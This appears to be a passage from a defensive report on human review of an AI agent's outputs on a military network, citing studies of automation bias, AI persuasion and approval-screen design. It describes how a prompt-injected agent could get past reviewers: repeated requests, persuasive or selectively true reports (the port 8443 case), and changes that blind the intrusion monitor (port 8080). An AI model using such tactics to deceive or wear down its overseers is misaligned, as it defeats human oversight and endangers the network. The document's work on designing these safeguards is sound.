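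The 80 prose reports are the hard case. Anthropic removes the agent's explanations from what Claude Code's classifier sees, so that the agent can't talk the classifier into a bad decision. That works for a command or a firewall change, which a program can judge without the argument for it. In a prose report the argument is the output, so removing it would leave the guard nothing to judge. A classifier can screen these reports, but it should not be the only thing that approves them until someone measures how well it resists persuasion.

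### Limiting repeated requests

Even a good reviewer fails against an attacker who can keep asking. If a reviewer misses a bad request with probability m, and each of n requests gets a fresh decision, the chance that at least one succeeds is

1 − (1 − m)ⁿ.

If review misses 10% of malicious requests, an attacker who makes ten has a 65% chance of getting at least one through, compared with 19% for two. The guard should therefore cap the number of requests and automatically refuse any beyond the cap.

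Real decisions are not fully independent. A reviewer may recognise a change they rejected earlier, which helps the defence, unless the agent has reworded it or the new version goes to a colleague. A cap is also of little use if the reviewer is poor, because at the testers' miss rate of 86.4%, a single request usually succeeds.

The designers have to decide what the cap counts. If it applies to each run of the agent, an attacker can reset the count by sending another vulnerability report, which starts a new run. A better cap counts requests that concern the same server or cite the same source. In the running example, six configuration changes cite one report. With a cap of two per source, the reviewers would see two of them, the guard would refuse the other four, and somebody would investigate the report. An attacker could get around the count by source by writing six different reports, but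 the count by server would still apply if all six changes concerned the same server.

Aljumaily, Alseelawi and Alshabandar (2026), in *Treating the Model as an Untrusted Component*, simulated the effect of such caps. Their simulated agent has 12 tools and works on 13 kinds of task, and an attacker controls it completely. It tries every attack available to it and keeps sending requests to a reviewer. The reviewer is a formula. The chance of catching a bad request is

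0.9 × max(0.3, 1 − 0.3L) × 0.93ᵏ,

where L is the average number of harmless requests the reviewer sees per task, and k is the number of earlier attempts and requests in the attack. L represents fatigue, and k represents the effect of being asked again and again. At the simulation's figure of 0.6 harmless requests per task, the reviewer catches 74% of bad requests at the start and 36% after ten earlier ones.

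The results below are for this reviewer as the only control on the agent's actions. Severe actions include changing a system's configuration or running a shell command.

| Requests allowed per run | Attacked runs with a severe action | Ordinary tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 17.3% | 95.4% |
| 2 | 37.4% | 99.4% |
| 4 | 73.2% | 99.5% |
| 8 | 97.8% | 99.5% |
| No limit | 100% | 99.5% |

A cap of two barely affects ordinary work and prevents most of the severe actions, though 37.4% is still far too high for a military network. Without a cap, the attacker succeeded in 92.6% of runs even when Aljumaily and colleagues removed both fatigue and the effect of repeated asking. Most of the attacker's success therefore comes from persistence, which rest breaks alone would not prevent.

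The simulation did much better when a strict program in front of the reviewer allowed only the actions that the task needed, and no severe action succeeded. Human approval for severe actions then made no difference, because the program had already blocked all the bad ones. Human review did help with less severe actions that the program had to permit, such as writing a report, after the agent had read untrusted text. It reduced the average harm from 0.69 to 0.26 on a ten-point scale. The program could not detect false contents in a permitted report, which is also the main problem with an enclave's prose.

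Aljumaily and colleagues state that their results on human approval come only from simulation. They assumed the 90% starting catch rate, the fatigue and the effect of repeated requests rather than measuring them in people. Under those assumptions, the table shows how quickly the risk grows with each extra request, but an organisation setting its own cap needs its own reviewers' miss rate.

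## How reviewers come to defer to a model or be misled by it

A rested, attentive reviewer can still approve a bad output. Sometimes the reviewer trusts the agent because it has nearly always been right, and so checks too little. At other times the reviewer checks carefully but is persuaded, because a prompt-injected model wrote the output to be convincing. More checking helps in the first case but much less in the second, where everything the reviewer sees may support the wrong answer.

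### Trusting a machine that is usually right

Psychologists divide automation bias into errors of commission, in which a person acts on a machine's wrong advice, and errors of omission, in which a person fails to act because the machine raised no alarm. If the agent in the vulnerability enclave wrongly marks server 14 as unaffected and an engineer therefore cancels a planned repair, the engineer has made an error of commission. If the agent reads a report of a serious flaw but doesn't mention it, and so nobody investigates, the engineers have made an error of omission.

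Release review can catch wrong advice but not missing advice, because an output the agent never wrote doesn't reach the queue. A trusted program can catch some omissions by counting records. Each report that enters the enclave should produce a record, and the program should raise an alarm if one is missing. The count won't catch a prose report that covers nine flaws and leaves out a tenth.

Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, reviewed the experiments on automation bias and complacency, which is the failure to monitor a machine that seems to be working. Complacency appears when people's other tasks compete with the machine for their attention. They found automation bias in experts as well as beginners, and in teams as well as individuals, and concluded that training and instructions do not prevent it. This research predates language models,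 but a reviewer who also answers the phone and clears filter alarms is in much the same position as the people in those experiments.

A more reliable machine can make the problem worse. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) quotes a review by Lyell and Coiera, which reported that people made significantly more automation-bias errors with an aid that was always highly accurate than with one whose accuracy varied. In the running example, 1,999 of every 2,000 outputs are good, so the reviewers have reason to relax.

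Reviewers can reasonably check less carefully if the agent's mistakes are few and random, because their time is limited, but not if an attacker chooses which outputs are wrong. The agent earned its good record when nobody had injected it, and one hostile document can change its behaviour from one output to the next. Even ten thousand accurate outputs are therefore almost no evidence about whether an attacker controls the agent now, though they are good evidence of its ability.

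### Friend or enemy in ten seconds

*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) provides the best experimental evidence on automation bias in military decisions. In the study, 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia, played an aircraft recognition game. Participants had seven or ten seconds to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own forces or an enemy's. They then received advice from either an AI or a human analyst and could keep or change their answer. They also learned whether the adviser had undergone extensive testing or was still in testing. The advice was right or wrong at random.

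People with the least knowledge and experience of AI changed their answer after AI advice about 20% of the time. The rate was 25% among people with somewhat more and 16% among those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn compare this pattern to the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overrate their grasp of it.

If the same thing happens as one person learns, a half-day introduction to AI could leave a reviewer more trusting than no introduction. But the survey compared different people and did not follow anyone through a course. Its measure also counts every change of answer, including changes from wrong to right, so a low rate isn't necessarily a sign of good judgement.

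Kahn and colleagues repeated the game in May 2025 with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. They compared the cadets with 702 people of similar age and education from the earlier survey, using only the easier rounds, in which participants could see enough of the aircraft to work out the answer. After adjusting for practice scores, age, sex, and knowledge of and attitudes to AI, they estimated that the chance of following wrong AI advice was 8.3% for the cadets and 18.2% for the survey group.

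This is encouraging for release review, and it fits poorly with the older conclusion that training doesn't help. But it is unclear what protected the cadets. Kahn and colleagues think the cadets' military and AI training probably did, but can't prove it. Once the analysis accounted for whether a person was a cadet or a member of the public, neither their background in AI nor their practice score predicted whether they would follow wrong advice. The public also played in 2022, three years before the cadets, when fewer people had used a language model and seen it make mistakes.

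The cadets also changed their answers nearly twice as often for an adviser that had been extensively tested as for one still in testing. That is sensible with an aircraft recogniser whose faults are random. But an enclave's agent can pass every test and later read a poisoned page, so a reviewer who gives its credentials the same weight will trust it too much once it has been compromised.

Kahn and colleagues also report the opposite error, with both groups rejecting correct AI advice in about 45% of rounds. If that rate carried over to an enclave, reviewers would throw away many good outputs. The figure is probably too high, because the analysis seems to include people who kept an answer that the AI agreed with. It covers 516 of the cadets' rounds, which is about the number of easier rounds in which they received any AI advice. The experiment could not measure errors of omission, because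 participants could change an answer only when the AI gave advice.

### The Patriot shootdowns

On 22 March 2003, early in the Iraq war, a US Army Patriot missile battery in Kuwait shot down a British Tornado that was returning to its base, killing both crew members. The Patriot's computer had classified the aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar, and its display showed the missile coming straight at the battery. The battery's operators queried the aircraft by IFF ("identification friend or foe"), a system in which a friendly aircraft automatically answers a coded radio signal, but got no reply. They had about one minute to decide whether to fire.

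According to the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), the Army trained Patriot crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. The RAF's board of inquiry counted this doctrine and training among eight groups of contributory factors. The computer's criteria for an anti-radiation missile were very broad because programmers had based them on missiles from all over the world rather than those Iraq was likely to have. The Tornado's IFF had a fault that its crew did not know about. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the Patriot crew could not see the wider picture of the airspace.

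Fox News' *Patriot Missile Problems Caused Friendly Fire Deaths* reports that Patriot batteries also shot down an American fighter during the invasion, bringing the deaths to three. The Defense Science Board (2005), a committee that advises the Pentagon, examined these incidents and similarly found that the Patriot worked largely automatically and that its operators had learned to trust the software. The board thought this design suited heavy missile attacks, but in 30 days of war Patriots engaged only nine ballistic missiles, while coalition aircraft flew some 41,000 sorties.

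Trusting the software was unwise in those conditions because, as with the guard's filters, false alarms make up a larger share of all alarms when real threats are rare. Even if the software mistook only one friendly flight in 10,000 for a missile, a rate invented for illustration, it would have raised about four false alarms over the whole war alongside nine real ones. Nearly a third of its alarms would have been for friendly aircraft.

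The shootdowns are weaker evidence of automation bias than people often assume. The crew that shot down the Tornado followed its rules of engagement, and nobody measured what its members were thinking. Caplin (2004), the British defence minister who reported the inquiry's findings to Parliament, said that no single cause was to blame. The findings are better evidence of how an organisation's decisions before an alarm affect its operators' response. The Army had taught its crews to recognise threats in general but not to identify false alarms, and it had sent this crew into action without information that might have contradicted the computer's classification. The Ministry of Defence thought the crew would have been more likely to recognise the Tornado as friendly if they had known more about the wider situation. It also found that if they had held their fire, the computer would probably have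 reclassified the aircraft as its flight path changed.

An organisation could easily prepare its release reviewers in the same way, by training them on good outputs and on what a real emergency looks like, giving them a queue to clear, and leaving them without the network's own records. The Defense Science Board recommended giving Patriot operators more oversight and control, and changing the system's software, displays and training. The extra control is useful only if operators can get information beyond what the computer has already given them.

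### What model-written argument does to opinions

The Tornado's flight path fooled the crew by accident, but an injected model can tailor its output to fool the particular person who will approve it. Researchers now have good measurements of how much model-written arguments persuade people.

The largest set of experiments comes from Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*. In three experiments, 76,977 adults in the UK rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100, and most of them then discussed it with one of 19 models that argued for an assigned position. The average conversation moved opinions by about nine points, and a single 200-word message moved them by about seven. A conversation was 41% to 52% more effective than a message from the same model.

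A release reviewer normally reads a finished report, so the single-message figure is the closer comparison. An organisation that lets reviewers question the agent about a report loses the small advantage of having them only read it.

Hackenburg and colleagues also used a model to check 466,769 factual claims from these conversations, after comparing its ratings with those of professional fact-checkers. The checking model rated 81% of the claims as accurate. The most persuasive versions of the models tended to be the least accurate. In the most persuasive conditions, opinions moved by about 16 points and 30% of the claims were inaccurate, compared with 16% in the average condition.

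The models' persuasiveness doesn't seem to have depended on false claims. When the researchers told one model to use made-up information, it became less accurate but no more persuasive. Across the experiments, models that made more factual claims tended to be more persuasive, and false claims had no effect beyond adding to the number of claims. So even a guard that caught every false claim would probably leave a hostile report with much of its force, since a report containing only true statements can still persuade.

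A second group of experiments compared models with experienced persuaders. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, recruited debaters who had reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition, canvassers from a fundraising firm, and members of the public. All of them tried to change strangers' views on UK policies in typed conversations, and the best performers in each group won cash prizes. The table gives the average shift on the 100-point scale, relative to a chat about an unrelated topic.

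| Persuader | Shift in opinion (points) |
|---|---|
| Ordinary members of the public | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 |
| Winners of a persuasion tournament | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 |
| The same debaters after coaching with the AI | 9.7 |
| AI held to human message length and speed | about 9.7 |
| AI without limits | about 14 |

None of the 275 people tested in the first two experiments was reliably better than the AI. The AI fell to the level of the coached debaters only when it had to write like them, with replies of about 55 words instead of 294 and a pause of a minute and a half before each. Its factual claims then fell from about 37 per conversation to about 12.

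For an enclave, this result is another reason to keep reports short, besides those already given for narrow formats. It doesn't prove that a length limit would work, because the experiment restricted length and speed together, and speed has no obvious equivalent in a written report.

People were poor judges of a persuader's honesty. Whether they felt that the persuader had lied or made things up was almost uncorrelated (0.05) with the share of the persuader's claims that were false. People who heard inaccurate claims felt they had learned as much as people who heard accurate ones.

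The AI could also change what people did with real money, though the sums were tiny. In a final experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. Talking to the AI raised the average donation by about 21p, compared with about 7p for talking to a professional canvasser. The effects on opinion mostly faded, from 12.9 points just after the conversation to 1.9 when the researchers asked again five to ten months later. But a reviewer who has to decide within 20 minutes would do so long before the effect had faded that much.

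### Why reasons can make a bad recommendation harder to refuse

An AI's explanation can mislead readers, although honest explanations often help them catch mistakes. In *Deceptive AI systems that give explanations are more convincing than honest AI*, Danry and colleagues (2024) collected 23,840 judgements from 1,192 participants. A deceptive AI was more persuasive when it explained its answer than when it gave only a false label, and its explanations were also more persuasive than honest ones.

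A plausible reason for this is that a reviewer given a bare recommendation, such as "open this port", has to look at the network to find out why the port should be opened. When the agent also gives reasons, that question appears to be answered already. The reviewer then only checks whether the reasons are true, and if they are, refusing seems obstinate. This is one argument for withholding the agent's reasons until the reviewer has formed a view.

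True reasons can mislead because the agent chose them. Suppose a reviewer starts out undecided about a change, with even odds that it is safe. Suppose also that each supporting fact is twice as likely to turn up if the change is safe as if it isn't. A reviewer who reads four such facts, and treats them as a fair and independent sample of what there is to know, should move to odds of

2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 16 to 1,

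or 94% confidence that the change is safe. But if the agent also found four equally strong facts on the other side and left them out, the complete evidence leaves the odds exactly where they started. The reviewer reasoned correctly from true statements and ended up badly overconfident. Checking the four facts again would not help, because the error lies in the assumption that the agent reported whatever it found.

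Longer reports also leave reviewers less time to check each claim. In the running example, the reviewer has six minutes for a prose report. That is 30 seconds per claim if the report makes 12 factual claims, but less than ten seconds if it makes 37, which is about as long as participants had to identify an aircraft. Most reviewers would check a few claims, find them correct and accept the rest. An attacker can exploit this by making sure that the easiest claims to check are true.

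### How far this applies to a trained reviewer

Nearly all of this evidence comes from studies whose participants and tasks differ from those in release review. The persuasion experiments asked members of the public for opinions on political questions, many of which have no correct answer. The participants risked nothing by being wrong, and their task was to talk, not to look things up. An engineer reviewing a firewall change, however, knows the subject, can consult records and can work out what the change will do.

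The size of the effects doesn't carry over either, so a 14-point shift on an opinion scale doesn't imply a 14% rise in bad approvals. Such a shift could decide the matter for a wavering reviewer and make no difference to one who had already seen that the change was dangerous.

There are reasons to expect trained reviewers to do better than these participants. The cadets resisted wrong advice better than the public did. In the experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, the AI's advantage over human persuaders was 5.4 points among people who already knew more about the issue and 7.0 among those who knew less. That difference is modest, and the figures measure the AI's lead over humans, not its total effect. A reviewer who signs each release by name also has a reason to check it that a survey participant lacks.

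Accountability can also make reviewers more likely to defer to a model. An officer who blocks an urgent repair may have to explain the delay, while one who approves it can cite a well-argued report from a trusted system in their defence. None of these experiments tested which effect is stronger.

Warnings seem to protect reviewers less than expertise does. Hackenburg and colleagues note that labelling messages as AI-written has not been found to make them less persuasive, and a release reviewer already knows that the output came from an AI. A more specific warning, such as a note that a report relies on a single anonymous source, may work better because the reviewer then knows where to look. Kahn and colleagues cite research by Romeo and Conti in which the most effective defences against automation bias were designs that made people verify the machine's output independently.

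Time pressure and secrecy make independent verification harder on a defence network. The Patriot crew had a single minute, and fatigue makes such pressure worse. A civilian engineer who doubts a recommended repair can search the web or phone the software's maker, but a reviewer on a secret network may have no web access, and calling the maker could reveal that the network runs the flawed product.

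Dependence on the enclave is probably the most serious problem, and it grows as the agent proves useful. An organisation sets up an enclave because its staff can't read everything themselves. If the agent does the job well for two years, analysts may stop reading the original reports, and the people who used to follow a product's weaknesses may move to other work. Reviewers will then know little beyond what the agent has told them. An expert will still understand firewalls but have no separate source for the facts of a particular case. The cadets' good result in the aircraft experiments offers little reassurance here, because it depends on the easier rounds, in which participants could see enough of the aircraft for themselves.

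A trained engineer with good records will probably refuse more bad changes than these studies suggest, but without the records may do no better than anyone else. The following invented case illustrates how much a review depends on what the reviewer can look up.

### A true report in favour of the wrong change

A program on a server accepts connections through a numbered port, and the firewall controls who can reach that port. Suppose the designers of the vulnerability enclave let the agent propose opening ports, because some repairs require it. A reviewer receives a proposal to open port 8443 on server 14 to outside connections, along with a report that contains five claims.

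- The program that engineers use to manage server 14 remotely has a serious flaw.
- Attackers are already exploiting this flaw on other networks.
- The program's maker has released a fix.
- The maker's support service can install the fix through port 8443.
- The firewall currently blocks that port.

All five are true, but the injected agent has left out the fact that an attacker can exploit the flaw only by connecting to port 8443. Server 14 is safe because that port is closed, and opening it would expose the server before the fix arrived.

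A reviewer who checks the report line by line will not discover this. The reviewer could confirm the flaw, the attacks and the fix from the maker's notice, and the blocked port from the firewall's settings, and find no mistakes. To refuse the change for the right reason, the reviewer has to know facts missing from the report.

| What the reviewer needs to know | Where to find it | The answer in this case |
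|---|---|---|
| Which program answers on port 8443 | Server 14's own configuration | The flawed management program |
| How an attacker reaches the flaw | The maker's full notice, obtained without going through the enclave | Only by connecting to port 8443 |
| Who could connect after the change | The proposed rule, tested by a program outside the enclave | Anyone on the outside network |
| Whether there is another way to install the fix | The maker's notice, or the engineer who looks after the server | An engineer can install it by hand |

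The first two answers together show that the change is dangerous. The last answer is enough to refuse it even if the reviewer suspects nothing, because the port doesn't need to be open if an engineer can carry the fix to the machine. Knowing who could connect would justify narrowing the rule to the maker's own addresses, which would reduce the danger but still open a path that nobody needs.

Two of these answers are in the maker's notice, which the reviewer may already have open. But a reviewer who opens the notice only to confirm that the flaw exists can stop after the first paragraph, before reaching the explanation of how an attacker gets in. If the proposal had arrived without a report, an engineer would probably have started by asking what was listening on port 8443, which leads quickly to the flaw. The report gives the engineer a good reason for opening the port before that question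 comes up.

The outcome also depends on how the notice reached the network. If the only copy is the agent's summary, even a careful reviewer can't find the missing fact. The reviewer should then refuse the change because nobody can say how the flaw works, and ask for the notice by another route. Waiting would do little harm, since server 14 is safe as long as the port stays closed, but the reviewer doesn't know that yet and has just read in the report that attackers are on their way.

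## Carrying out a review and approving exactly what was seen

Suppose the agent in the vulnerability enclave proposes closing port 8080 on server 14 because the program behind that port has a serious flaw. The flaw is real and closing the port looks cautious, but the network's intrusion monitor also collects server 14's alarms through that port. If an attacker planted the proposal and has another way into the server, closing the port will hide the break-in.

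A reviewer can catch this in a few minutes if the review runs in a sensible order.

1. Software outside the enclave displays the change and its computed effect.
2. The reviewer consults a source the agent did not supply.
3. The reviewer records a judgement before seeing the agent's reasons.
4. The reviewer then reads the reasons, if at all.
5. Where a bad change could do serious harm, a second person decides separately.
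6. The reviewers sign the exact change. Their approval expires and permits nothing else.
7. The change goes first to a stage where an engineer can undo it.

### What the approval screen shows

Wang, Li and Tian (2026), in *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem*, found that 15 of the 21 agent products they examined already ask people to approve single actions. The prompt usually shows the command the agent wants to run, but the command may reveal little about what will happen. In an example from Zhong and colleagues, the prompt displays only a routine command to build a program, but that command also runs a hidden script that reads the user's secret key.

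A program can compute much of the effect of a firewall change. It compares the connections the current rules allow with those the proposed rules would allow, and displays the difference. It can then search the traffic log for machines that recently used the affected connections. For port 8080, the screen might show that the change stops all connections to server 14 on that port, and that two machines used them in the last month: an engineer's workstation and the intrusion monitor. The reviewer then learns about the monitor without having to think to ask.

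Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, tested how much the review screen matters. They assigned 80 volunteers to four different screens, 20 to each, and asked them to review requests from an agent that handled email, documents and purchasing. Each volunteer reviewed 12 requests, half of which broke a restriction the user had set. In one scenario, the user wants an auditor to receive summary totals only. Hostile text in a supplier's note gets the agent to copy the raw invoices into a file. The agent then asks to send that file to the auditor, and the tool, recipient and file name all look right.

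| What the screen showed | Bad requests approved | Good requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16 seconds |
| The exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23 seconds |
| The details, the user's restriction and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 39 seconds |
| The same facts, with the combined effect stated | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33 seconds |

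Most of the improvement came from giving reviewers more facts. The benefit of stating the effect is less certain. Compared with the log, it reduced bad approvals by an estimated 7.9 percentage points, but the 95% range runs from 19.7 points fewer to 3.8 points more. It also made no difference where the violation depended on a chain of several earlier steps. Volunteers with the best screen still approved nearly a quarter of the bad requests, although half of the requests they saw were bad. Reviewers of an enclave's output, where one item in 2,000 is bad, may well do worse.

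Some details of the design are still worth copying. The effect statement came from a record kept by trusted software, not from the agent's own account of what it had done. The statement described the effect without calling it safe or unsafe, and reviewers could open the events behind it. The user's restriction appeared at the top in the user's own words. On a military network, the equivalent restriction might be a standing rule that nothing may interrupt intrusion monitoring.

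Reviewers may trust the effect statement even when it is wrong. In a separate test, the software behind the screen recognised 107 of 120 violations, missed seven and returned "unknown" for six. Hossain and colleagues did not test whether people notice a wrong statement. They cite *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026), in which a display that helped people find an agent's errors faster also raised their false confidence. If the traffic log has a gap, the screen should show it, and the reviewer should not approve the change until somebody fills it.

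### Deciding before reading the reasons

After studying the effect, the reviewer opens a record from outside the enclave, such as server 14's own configuration. The reviewer should find this record without using a link in the proposal, because an injected agent could link to a page the attacker wrote. Designers can help by putting these records one click away, because a reviewer with 20 minutes for the whole change is likely to skip a check that takes 15.

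The reviewer then records "approve", "refuse" or "cannot tell", with a sentence on what they checked. The software makes the agent's reasons available only after that.

Experiments support this order, but the benefit is modest. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) showed people pictures of meals and asked them to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates. A simulated AI identified that ingredient correctly three times out of four. Some participants saw its suggestion and explanation immediately. Others saw them only after making their own decision, waiting 30 seconds or pressing a button.

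When the AI picked the wrong ingredient, participants who immediately saw its suggestion followed it 64% of the time, compared with 48% for those given one of the delays. They picked the right ingredient 8% of the time, compared with 27% for those given a delay. But people with no AI were right 49% of the time, so the delays recovered less than half of the accuracy lost to the bad advice. Buçinca and colleagues combined the results for the three kinds of delay, so it is unclear how much deciding first helps on its own. Participants also gave the worst ratings to the designs that helped most, and busy reviewers may push to have such a step removed.

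A later experiment isolated the effect of deciding first. In *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process*, Agudo, Liberal and colleagues (2024) asked 150 people to judge from witness statements whether defendants were guilty. In the last of three cases, an AI gave a verdict that contradicted the statements. Of the people who judged before seeing this verdict, 66.2% were right, compared with 36.8% of those who judged after seeing it. But once the first group had seen the verdict and could revise their answers, only 43.2% were right.

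A reviewer who can freely revise a recorded judgement may therefore lose most of the benefit. A better rule is that, after reading the agent's reasons, the reviewer can always change an approval to a refusal, but can change a refusal to an approval only because of a new fact that the reviewer has confirmed outside the enclave. The log keeps both the original and the revised judgement.

This rule will delay some good repairs. In the experiment by Agudo and colleagues, seeing the AI's verdict first helped people when the AI was right. Of those who saw it first, 63.2% judged both of these cases correctly, compared with 35.1% of those who had to judge without it. The delay is usually tolerable in an enclave, because a refused change can be resubmitted with better evidence.

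Often the reviewer doesn't need to read the agent's reasons. If the effect and the outside records already justify the change, the reasons add little. If the effect and records show that the change would cut off the intrusion monitor, reading the reasons can only lead the reviewer into a mistake. The reasons are most useful after the reviewer has answered "cannot tell", when they may suggest a fact to look up.

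Deciding first does not help when the reviewer independently makes the same mistake as the agent. Kokje, Lermer and colleagues (2026), in *AI-augmented decision-making in face matching*, had 86 people judge whether two photographs showed the same person. In one condition, participants decided first and saw the AI's answer only if it disagreed with theirs. They accepted wrong advice in 0.9% of trials, compared with 2.1% when they saw the advice from the start. But in another 1.9% of trials, their first answer matched the AI's error, so nothing prompted them to look again. Overall accuracy was about the same either way. In release review, a change goes through when the reviewer and the agent agree, so the errors they share are the most dangerous.

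### What a second reviewer adds

Suppose two reviewers each miss 20% of bad changes, and a change needs approval from both. If their misses are unrelated, the share of bad changes that gets past both is

0.20 × 0.20 = 4%.

If the second reviewer misses 60% of the changes that the first one missed, it is

0.20 × 0.60 = 12%.

Out of 100 bad changes, one reviewer lets through 20, and adding a colleague reduces that to 12 instead of 4. The colleague may miss 20 of the 100 in either case, but here 12 of those are changes the first reviewer also missed.

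People may also check less carefully when they know that someone else is checking, which psychologists call social loafing. Cymek (2018), in *Redundant Automation Monitoring*, had people cross-check an automated system, alone or with a partner, while doing other tasks. People who had a partner and knew that only the team's result would count found 25% fewer failures than people working alone. The pairs' combined results were no better than one person's. When people with partners expected feedback on their own performance, they checked about as carefully as people working alone, and pairs found more failures than individuals did.

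Hospitals have used double checks for decades, and their experience suggests that adding a second signature may not reduce errors. In *Associations between double-checking and medication administration errors* (Westbrook et al., 2021), observers followed 298 nurses in a children's hospital. The rules required two nurses to check 3,563 of the doses, but the check was independent for only 36 (1.0%). For 3,296 (92.5%), one nurse gave the other information that could influence the result, for example by stating the dose before the colleague had worked it out. The required checks took 6.4 minutes on average and were not significantly associated with fewer errors.

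These findings are compatible with a moderate benefit from double checks, because only 231 of those doses had an incomplete check or none. The 36 independent checks are too few to judge that method. *Oncology nurses' beliefs and attitudes towards the double-check of chemotherapy medications* describes an older comparison that found 2.12 errors per 1,000 medications with two checkers and 2.98 with one. But a joint check can fail completely under pressure. In *Medication errors during simulated paediatric resuscitations*, a double check could have stopped 29 errors, but all 29 reached the simulated patient. In 14 of these cases, the nurses went over the incorrect step together without noticing the mistake.

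Keeping the reviewers apart seems to work better. Cymek (2024), in *Effects of blinded and nonblinded sequential human redundancy on inspection effort*, asked people to search blurred images for a rare letter, a task modelled on breast cancer screening. Pairs who could not see each other's results together found 71% of the targets, compared with 40% for people working alone. Two people who each independently found 40% would be expected to find about 64% together.

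In a second experiment, the later inspectors saw marks that seemed to come from a very reliable partner, and they spent less time on each image than those who inspected first. When the marks stopped, they still found about as many targets as people working alone, so hiding the partner's results made little difference in this task. Hiding them mattered more in an earlier study that Cymek describes, in which people had several tasks at once and the later inspector checked substantially less. An organisation should hide the first verdict anyway, because doing so takes almost no effort.

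None of these experiments had an attacker. Separation alone is a weak defence against one, so reviewers also need different information. Two reviewers who never speak can still make the same mistake if they read the same misleading report, just as the Northern Ireland police reviewers all looked at the same spreadsheet tab.

| Arrangement | Shared error it reduces | What could still fool both reviewers |
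|---|---|---|
| Neither sees the other's verdict before deciding | Deferring to a colleague | A misleading proposal that both read |
| Each gets feedback on their own decisions | Leaving the work to the other person | A danger neither knows enough to recognise |
| One uses the server's configuration, the other the software maker's notice | A mistake or gap in one record | A fact missing from both |
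| One asks what the change would do, the other whether the repair needs it | Following the same line of thought | A harmful change that also repairs something |
| Only one reads the agent's reasons | Being persuaded by the same argument | A bad change that looks harmless on the screen |

One reviewer might study who uses port 8080 while the other looks for a different way to deal with the flaw. The second reviewer might find a better change, such as blocking every machine except the intrusion monitor.

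Requiring two approvals also stops more good changes. If each reviewer wrongly refuses 5% of them, and these mistakes are unrelated, the pair refuses 9.75%, or about two of the enclave's 20 daily changes instead of one. Letting a third person settle disagreements would let more bad changes through. If all three reviewers independently miss 20% of bad changes, the share getting through rises from 4% to 10.4%. It is safer for a refusal to stand until somebody confirms a new fact. The reviewers can discuss the case once both verdicts are in the log.

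### Signing the exact change

Approvals have failed when the system executed something different from what the reviewer saw. An approval should therefore be valid only for the exact content on the screen.

Trusted software writes the firewall command, displays it, and calculates its hash, a short code that in practice changes if anyone alters even one character. Each reviewer signs that hash with a digital key that the agent cannot access. The signature also covers the server's identity, the version of the firewall rules in force, an expiry time, and a number that can be used only once. Just before release, the guard calculates the hash again and checks the other details. If anything differs, it rejects the change.

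*Beyond Approved Actions* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents EffectMatch, a system that ties approvals to circumstances in this way. In the paper's main example, a company approves marking an invoice as paid but then bars the supplier. The old approval must no longer work, even though the command is unchanged. Likewise, if a colleague edits the firewall ten minutes after the reviewers sign, the approval should lapse, because the reviewers saw an effect computed from the old rules. The software can then recompute the effect and request a new approval.

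The one-use number prevents the system from carrying out the same action twice if it crashes halfway through a change and tries again. EffectMatch marks an approval as used before it acts, so a retry cannot reuse it. The agent also has no part in defining what the approval covers or in reporting what happened. Zhang and colleagues argue that otherwise the agent would be vouching for itself.

### Trying the change where someone can undo it

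Executing exactly the approved command can still have effects that nobody approved. In the invoice example, the database automatically creates a notification when the invoice's status changes. EffectMatch makes the change provisionally, records everything that happened, and compares that with the approval. The system makes the change permanent if the two match and reverses it if they differ. If it can't establish everything that changed, it does not treat the change as a success.

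In a test with 12 business tasks, EffectMatch allowed every clean run and rejected the mismatches in all 39 combinations of task and fault, each repeated three times. Zhang and colleagues chose the faults themselves. The method works only where the software can watch or block every route through which a command could make a lasting change, which is easier in a restricted database than on a whole network.

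For a firewall, engineers can load the new rules onto a test copy and replay recorded traffic. They then apply the rules to the live firewall with a timer that restores the old ones after, say, ten minutes unless an engineer confirms that everything still works. If both reviewers had overlooked the intrusion monitor, its alarms would stop arriving at this stage. The engineer has to check for that before confirming, so the list of connections to test should come from the network's records, not the agent.

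A timer can't undo an intrusion, so when a change opens a port, as the port 8443 proposal does, the test copy has to reveal the danger before the rules go live. The software practitioners interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) cared about whether they could undo an agent's action and work out afterwards what had happened. The provisional stage should therefore keep a record of the old rules, the new rules and the test results.

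### Whether to show the reviewer the attacker's text

The reviewers of the port 8080 change don't need to read the vulnerability report that prompted it, because the network's records show what the change would do. Reviewers do need the original for other outputs. If the agent writes that a report describes no way to attack the server from outside, they have to read the report to check whether that is true.

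But an attacker may have written that report. A person is less likely than a model to obey an instruction like "approve this", but may well believe a forged statement from the software's maker. Opening the original file could also compromise the reviewer's computer, which may hold the signing key.

| What the approver receives | What it makes possible | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing from the original | Checking claims against outside records | The agent's omissions can go unnoticed |
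| Passages chosen by the agent and matched to the original by a program | Catching invented quotations | The agent decides what to leave out |
| The whole original as plain text | Finding omissions and misreadings | The attacker's argument reaches the person who approves |
| The original file | Seeing diagrams and layout as well | Hidden content and attacks on the viewing software |
| Answers from a colleague who reads the original but cannot approve anything | Finding omissions while shielding the approver | The colleague may be misled, and the work takes longer |

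People may not use passages linked to claims, even though they are convenient. *PaperTrail* (2026) tested an interface that linked claims in a model's answers about research papers to the supporting evidence. The 26 participants said they trusted the model less with these links than without them, but how much they relied on it did not change significantly.

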